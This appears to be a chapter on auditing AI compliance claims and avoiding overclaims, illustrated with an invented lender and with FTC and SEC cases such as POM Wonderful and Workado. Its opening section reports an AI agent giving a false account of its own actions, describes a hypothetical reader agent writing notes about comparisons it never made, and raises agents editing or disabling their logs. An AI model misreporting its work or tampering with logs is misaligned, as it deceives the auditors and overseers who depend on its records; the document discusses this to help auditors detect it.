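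AI systems produce many of the records in an AI audit. An agent may summarise what it did, explain a decision or report that it has finished a check. Auditors should treat these accounts much as they treat an employee's answer to a question, which is the weakest kind of evidence about whether a control worked. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had given a false account of its own actions.

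An agent's account can also be wrong without any deceit, since language models sometimes generate false statements. Whatever the cause, an auditor needs a record that the agent did not write. Suppose Tarnbrook's payslip reader must also compare each payslip with the applicant's bank statement, and it writes "Income matches bank statement" on 1,000 applications. The document store's own log shows that the reader opened only 870 of the statements, so the other 130 notes describe comparisons it could not have made. The log does not show whether the reader compared the figures correctly for the 870, so a person should repeat a sample of those comparisons.

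This works only if the agent cannot change the document store's log. An auditor should check whether the agent's permissions let it edit or delete entries, or turn off logging. A hash chain with codes held elsewhere would reveal edits, but it would not show whether the agent's notes were true.

Language models also weaken the clues that raised suspicion about Delve's clients. When software pastes one template into 494 reports, the same word is missing from each. A language model could write 494 different versions at little cost, with varied sentences, plausible staff numbers and a few believable exceptions. It could also write 30,000 distinct review notes for Tarnbrook's underwriters. Varied wording is no longer good evidence that a person did the work, so auditors will have to rely more on access logs, outside confirmation and re-performance.

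In an October 2026 practice aid, AICPA warns financial auditors about the quality of a company's data, false output from models, bias and results that are hard to explain, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). Auditors who use AI tools remain responsible for their conclusions. More detailed guidance on judging evidence from companies that use AI is still to come.

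Testing an agent directly reduces reliance on its own records. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering in October 2026, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and includes technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance calls the offering promising but cautions that better methods don't guarantee credible results without competent and independent assessors.

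The quarterly tests improve on a certificate that doesn't cover how an agent behaves. But AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, as Zeltser notes, whereas outside accreditation bodies check those who certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, so two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements. A customer should ask which version of the standard the auditor used, which version of the agent they tested, and what the supplier has changed since the last test.

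## When a compliance claim exceeds its evidence

A compliance claim is an overclaim if it is broader or stronger than the evidence behind it, even when the company's records are genuine and carefully made. If Tarnbrook tests one version of its loan model and then advertises "fair AI lending", the test may be sound, but it covers only a small part of that claim.

### The full form of a compliance claim

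A complete compliance claim has six parts: this object, in this version, met this criterion, over this period, as judged by this party, with this strength of assurance. Tarnbrook's might read:

> Dunmere, an independent accounting firm, concluded with reasonable assurance that, in all material respects, Tarnbrook's underwriters reviewed the refusals recommended by version 3 of its loan model before the refusal letters went out. The conclusion covers 1 April to 30 September 2026.

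An overclaim drops or widens at least one part. (Dunmere is as invented as Tarnbrook.)

| Part | In Tarnbrook's claim | What an overclaim might put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Underwriters' reviews of recommended refusals | "Our AI" |
| Version | Version 3 of the model | No version |
| Criterion | A review before the letter goes out | "Responsible lending" |
| Period | 1 April to 30 September 2026 | "Always" |
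| Judge | Dunmere, an outside firm | "Audited", with no name |
| Strength | Reasonable assurance | "Guaranteed" |

An advertisement rarely has room for all six parts, but it can link to a page that includes them. If the criterion is ambiguous, the company should also explain its interpretation, as OpenAI did in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes a similar list for developers' safety claims: the subject, scope, threat model, threshold, evidence and consequence. The threat model describes who might cause harm and how. The consequence is what the developer decides because of the result, such as delaying a release. Both are worth adding to a claim about severe risks. Samadi also includes implied claims, such as a table of scores that suggests a risk is under control.

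### Eight ways to overclaim

#### No criterion that the company could fail

Suppose Tarnbrook publishes the sentence "Our lending AI is NIST compliant." Its evidence is a policy file, a model card, a benchmark report and a spreadsheet linking them to NIST's subcategories. The spreadsheet shows that Tarnbrook did some work under many headings. The mistake is to treat that work as a pass, because NIST sets no pass mark. A lender whose model recommended refusing 40% of good borrowers could publish the same sentence. Tarnbrook could write instead:

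> Using version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, we decided that our model may recommend refusing no more than 15% of borrowers who would have repaid. In our own test on 40,000 loans from 2024, version 3 of the model recommended refusing 12% of such borrowers.

Readers can now ask to see the test, and they can also object that 15% is too generous.

#### From the model to the whole system

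The claim that "women and men have nearly equal chances of getting a Tarnbrook loan" is based on the data team's fairness test, in which the model's approval rate for women was 97% of the rate for men. But underwriters make the final decision whenever the model recommends refusal, and the test excluded those decisions, so it doesn't show how often women and men actually get loans.

Suppose the model approves 68% of men and 66% of women. Underwriters then overturn a quarter of the refusals for men and a tenth of those for women. The final approval rates are 76% for men and 69.4% for women, so the ratio falls from 97% to 91%. Until Tarnbrook has checked the final decisions, it should claim less:

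> On all our 2024 applications, before human review, version 3 of our model approved women at 97% of the rate for men. We have not yet compared final decisions for women and men.

#### From a sample to every use

Tarnbrook advertises that its AI "reads income documents with 93% accuracy" because the payslip reader got 93% of 1,000 randomly chosen payslips right. The test was good, but it contained only payslips. Self-employed applicants send tax returns, and nobody knows how well the reader handles those. If tax returns made up a fifth of all documents and the reader got 60% of them right, its overall accuracy would be about 86%, below the bank's requirement of 90%.

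> Our reader entered the right income for 93% of 1,000 payslips chosen at random from September's applications, with a margin of error of 2 points. We have not tested it on tax returns.

#### From an old version to the current one

In November 2026, Tarnbrook's website still carries the line "Our loan model is independently tested." An outside tester examined version 3, but Tarnbrook replaced it with version 4 on 5 October. The sentence was true when Tarnbrook wrote it, but the replacement made it misleading.

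> An outside tester examined version 3 of our model, which we used until 4 October 2026. Nobody outside Tarnbrook has tested version 4, which we use now.

Few marketing teams would choose to publish the second sentence. Tarnbrook could also remove the old claim on the day it switches models. This would be easier if the release checklist included a search for published claims about the old version.

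#### From policy to practice

"A person reviews every refusal" describes what happens, but Tarnbrook's only evidence for it may be the rule in its policy file. Suppose Dunmere draws 300 of the year's refusals at random and finds that underwriters reviewed 297 of them in time.

> Our policy requires an underwriter to review every recommended refusal before the letter goes out. In a random sample of 300 refusals from 2026, Dunmere found that underwriters had done so for 297.

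The rule requires a review of every refusal, but the three failures in the sample show that some went out without one. Up to about 2.6% of all refusals, or nearly 800 of 30,000, could plausibly have gone out unreviewed.

#### From a good process to a safe outcome

Suppose Tarnbrook obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and announces, "Our certification means that we judge your application accurately and fairly." But the certification body did not measure how many good borrowers the model turns away. A reader may still reasonably gain a little confidence from the certificate, because a well-run management system may make accurate decisions more likely.

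> Our management system for the loan model is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 until June 2029. The certificate does not cover the accuracy or fairness of individual decisions. We publish separate test results for those.

#### From no problem found to no problem

Tarnbrook received no complaints of age discrimination in 2026 and concludes that "our model does not discriminate by age". Refused applicants seldom know how the company treated anyone else, so few would know they had grounds to complain. If the model had unfairly refused 100 older applicants, and each had a 1% chance of complaining, the chance of no complaints would be 37% (0.99^100).

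> We received no complaints of age discrimination in 2026. We have not compared approval rates by age.

The corrected version sounds much worse, because it reveals that nobody looked. The best correction is to run the comparison and publish the result.

#### From self-assessment to independent review

A compliance vendor sells Tarnbrook a questionnaire based on NIST's framework. Tarnbrook's own staff fill it in, the software calculates a score, and the vendor supplies a badge that reads "Independently assessed". Although the questions came from outside Tarnbrook, no outsider looked at the records behind the answers.

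> Our compliance team completed a vendor's questionnaire on NIST's framework in May 2026. Nobody outside Tarnbrook checked the answers.

Companies should describe internal audits just as carefully. "Our internal audit team reviewed the model" is accurate, but "independently reviewed" would mislead most readers.

### The reasonable-basis rule

In the United States, overstating compliance can also break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, including by lenders that are not banks. Under the agency's policy statement (FTC, 1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product before publishing it. The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the company has some support for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none.

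How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. Tarnbrook can cheaply test its model on past loans, and a false claim about wrongful refusals could lead people to waste an application, so the FTC would probably expect a proper test.

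A company that says it has a certain level of evidence must have at least that level. If Tarnbrook advertises that "independent tests prove" its model is accurate, a good internal test is not enough. The rule also covers implied claims if they are a reasonable reading of the advertisement.

A company must also have its evidence before it makes the claim. If Tarnbrook advertises a 12% rate of wrongful refusals in March but runs its first test in June, it broke the rule in March even if the test confirms the figure. The FTC may consider the later result when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek, but the result doesn't excuse the company. Approval from an industry's self-regulatory body doesn't automatically protect a company either, so a vendor's badge presumably wouldn't.

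The standard is higher for some claims. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, a claim about a product's safety features needs competent and reliable scientific evidence. An AI developer that advertises its safeguards against misuse might well be making such a claim.

### Rulings, settlements and open inquiries

Complaints, settlements and rulings differ in how far the allegations have been tested. In a complaint, an agency alleges that a company broke the law. In a settlement, the company agrees to terms, often without admitting anything, and no court tests the allegations. A ruling follows a contested case in which the company could present its defence. The best-known recent ruling on the reasonable-basis rule concerns fruit juice, while the AI cases below ended in settlements.

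#### The ruling against POM Wonderful

POM Wonderful advertised that its pomegranate products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction, and cited medical studies. The FTC found the advertisements deceptive, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld nearly all of the agency's decision in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

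The FTC asks what an advertisement claims, whether the claim is false, misleading or unsupported, and whether it would matter to buyers. To decide what the advertisement claims, the FTC considers the overall impression and counts any reading that a "significant minority of reasonable consumers" would share. If some loan applicants would take "NIST compliant" to mean that a government agency had approved Tarnbrook's model, the FTC could hold Tarnbrook responsible for that reading even if the company meant something else.

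The agency also distinguishes between claiming that a product works and claiming that science has established this. A company that makes the stronger claim without specifying the evidence must have enough evidence to satisfy experts in the field. "Our model is scientifically proven to be accurate" may therefore need more support than "our model is accurate."

One of POM's studies measured erectile function in two ways. On a validated 15-question scale, the juice did no better than a placebo, since chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 72% of the time. On the other measure, a single question that nobody had validated, that probability was 5.8%, just above the usual 5% cutoff. POM promoted only the single-question result. A software supplier does the same when it runs two benchmarks and advertises only the better score.

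POM had called some of its results "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". The court accepted the FTC's view that such adjectives did not change the overall impression when the advertisement described the results in glowing terms. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed that impression.

The FTC had barred the company from making any future claim about disease without at least two randomised controlled trials. The D.C. Circuit sided with the company on this one point, finding too little justification for always requiring a second trial.

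#### The Workado settlement

Workado sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, using research abstracts written half by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado allegedly took its figure from the students' test on academic text and never tested the tool on the marketing copy its customers submitted. The students had also published results for a mix of human and AI text that was not academic. The model's best accuracy on that mix was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

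When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it contrasted the advertised 98% with an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content. That comparison is unfair to Workado because the 53.2% covers only AI-written text, which the announcement didn't mention. Accuracy counts correct answers on both human and AI text, so the figure to compare with the advertised 98.3% is 74.5%. If the 74.5% and 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, which would matter to a teacher worried about falsely accusing a student. The FTC's case doesn't depend on the difference, because both figures are far below 98%.

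The parties settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* imposes no fine, but it requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim about how well its detectors work. A company under such an order would be taking a risk if it left an old accuracy figure on its website after the evidence was out of date.

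Workado must also keep records that an auditor of any benchmark claim would want. These records include the test data and its sources, the steps taken to avoid overlap with the training data, and the reasons the test data suits the expected uses. Workado must keep any evidence that contradicts a claim, including customers' complaints.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require outside testing. The agency declined because it considered the order sufficient, so Workado may rely on its own tests if they are good enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim, which would have made the evidence easier for customers to see. The final order omits this duty, though one clause still refers to it by title. The FTC can demand the evidence, but the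 order gives customers no right to it.

#### The securities settlements

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment advisers and what companies tell investors. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which it accused of marketing uses of AI that did not exist. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties (SEC, 2024). Neither firm admitted or denied the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024).

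In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders (SEC, 2025). Presto had told investors that its product eliminated human order-taking. Cooley PubCo (2025) reports that, according to the SEC's order, the first version of Presto's own technology needed a human agent for every customer order. The SEC also charged Presto with failing to disclose that many of its units ran on another company's technology. Presto agreed to an order to stop such violations but paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary.

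Presto made a version of the mistake about models and systems. If restaurants received correct orders, people and software had produced them together, but Presto credited only the software. Tarnbrook would do the same if it advertised how few good borrowers "our AI" turns away, using figures measured after its underwriters had corrected the model's mistakes.

The SEC may bring more such cases. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters did not name any company under review.

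#### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible violations of consumer-protection law, as part of an investigation it opened that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency declined to comment further.

Most of the detail comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), that person described demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The person also expected the FTC to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

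If the account is right, the FTC will be able to compare what the companies told customers with their internal records. But it had announced no charges against either company, and because a subpoena is a request for evidence, the inquiry is not a sign that the agency has found an overclaim.

If the FTC brings a case, the companies' good faith might not protect them. State laws on frontier developers excuse a false statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. But under the FTC Act, the D.C. Circuit has explained, the agency can obtain an order against deceptive advertising without proving that the company knew it was deceptive, as long as the agency seeks no money.

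### Do strict standards discourage disclosure?

A company that publishes nothing can't overclaim. If regulators punish inaccurate statements, lawyers may advise companies to stay silent, and readers could end up knowing less. This would affect small companies most, because they have less money for testing.

A strict rule on evidence makes compliance claims more reliable, but it also stops some true ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 lenders have a person review every refusal. With no rule, all 100 advertise human review, so readers learn nothing from the claim. Under a strict rule, only 55 lenders still advertise it: 50 of the 60 that do the reviews and 5 of the 40 that don't. Readers can now be 91% confident in the claim. But ten lenders that do the reviews no longer say so, and readers will see only a 22% chance that a lender without the claim does them.

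POM made a similar argument, that clinical trials were too expensive, and the D.C. Circuit answered that a company that cannot afford strong evidence may make a weaker claim and disclose its limits. Most of Tarnbrook's corrected sentences do this and cost almost nothing to produce. The ten silent lenders could each write, "Our policy requires a review of every refusal, but nobody has checked whether staff follow it."

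The objection is still partly right. Few companies want to disclose what they don't know while a competitor makes a vague boast. The reasonable-basis rule applies to objective claims, so "we care deeply about fairness" carries little legal risk, while "12% of good borrowers" invites a challenge. A regulator that pursued only precise claims would push companies towards vague ones. To avoid this, it could pursue unsupported broad claims first, such as "NIST compliant", and treat honest mistakes in well-documented figures more leniently.

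### Do readers already discount such claims?

Experienced buyers know that companies exaggerate in their marketing. A risk manager at the bank may take "NIST compliant" to mean "has some policies", in which case the exaggeration does little damage.

But readers can't discount a claim accurately unless they know which part of it is missing. A sceptical customer of Workado might have cut 98% to 90% and still expected far more than 74.5%. Another might have assumed the tool was useless, although it could have worked very well on research abstracts. The error came from the kind of text the students had tested, which customers couldn't have discovered through a general suspicion of advertising.

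Discounting is also unfair to careful companies. If the bank assumes that every lender exaggerates, Tarnbrook gains little from describing its evidence accurately, and may lose business to a competitor whose larger claims still look stronger after the discount. Readers also differ in what they know. The bank can send an auditor, but someone applying for a $5,000 loan probably doesn't know that NIST issues no certificates. Companies that exaggerate seem to expect some readers to believe them, or they would have little reason to do it.

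### When "aligned with" is honest

Tarnbrook can honestly call its risk management "aligned with" NIST's framework if it used the framework to decide what to do and can point to the parts it used. "Aligned with" suits voluntary guidance better than "compliant with" because it doesn't imply a pass mark. But it is a less honest description if staff only matched existing policies to NIST's headings and changed nothing. In that case, "we compared our policies with NIST's framework" would be more accurate.

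The softer wording is not enough by itself. If Tarnbrook prints "aligned with NIST" beside an official-looking seal, many readers will probably take it as a claim of approval, much as POM's readers could take a "promising" study as proof. The statement should come with the version, the date, the parts that the company used and left out, and the identity of whoever made the judgement:

> We used version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to plan how we manage our loan model. As of 1 December 2026, our own staff judge that we carry out 41 of its 72 subcategories. The attached list gives our evidence for each, and our reasons for leaving out the other 31. NIST does not certify organisations, and nobody outside Tarnbrook has checked the list.

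An auditor could test that statement by picking ten of the 41 subcategories at random and asking for the evidence. A reader might also notice that the 31 missing subcategories include all those on monitoring after release.

"Aligned with" is too vague to describe compliance with a binding obligation. A lender covered by Colorado's new law or a frontier developer in California that called its practices "aligned with" the law would leave open whether it had complied. It should state which duties it has met, over what period, and any it has missed.
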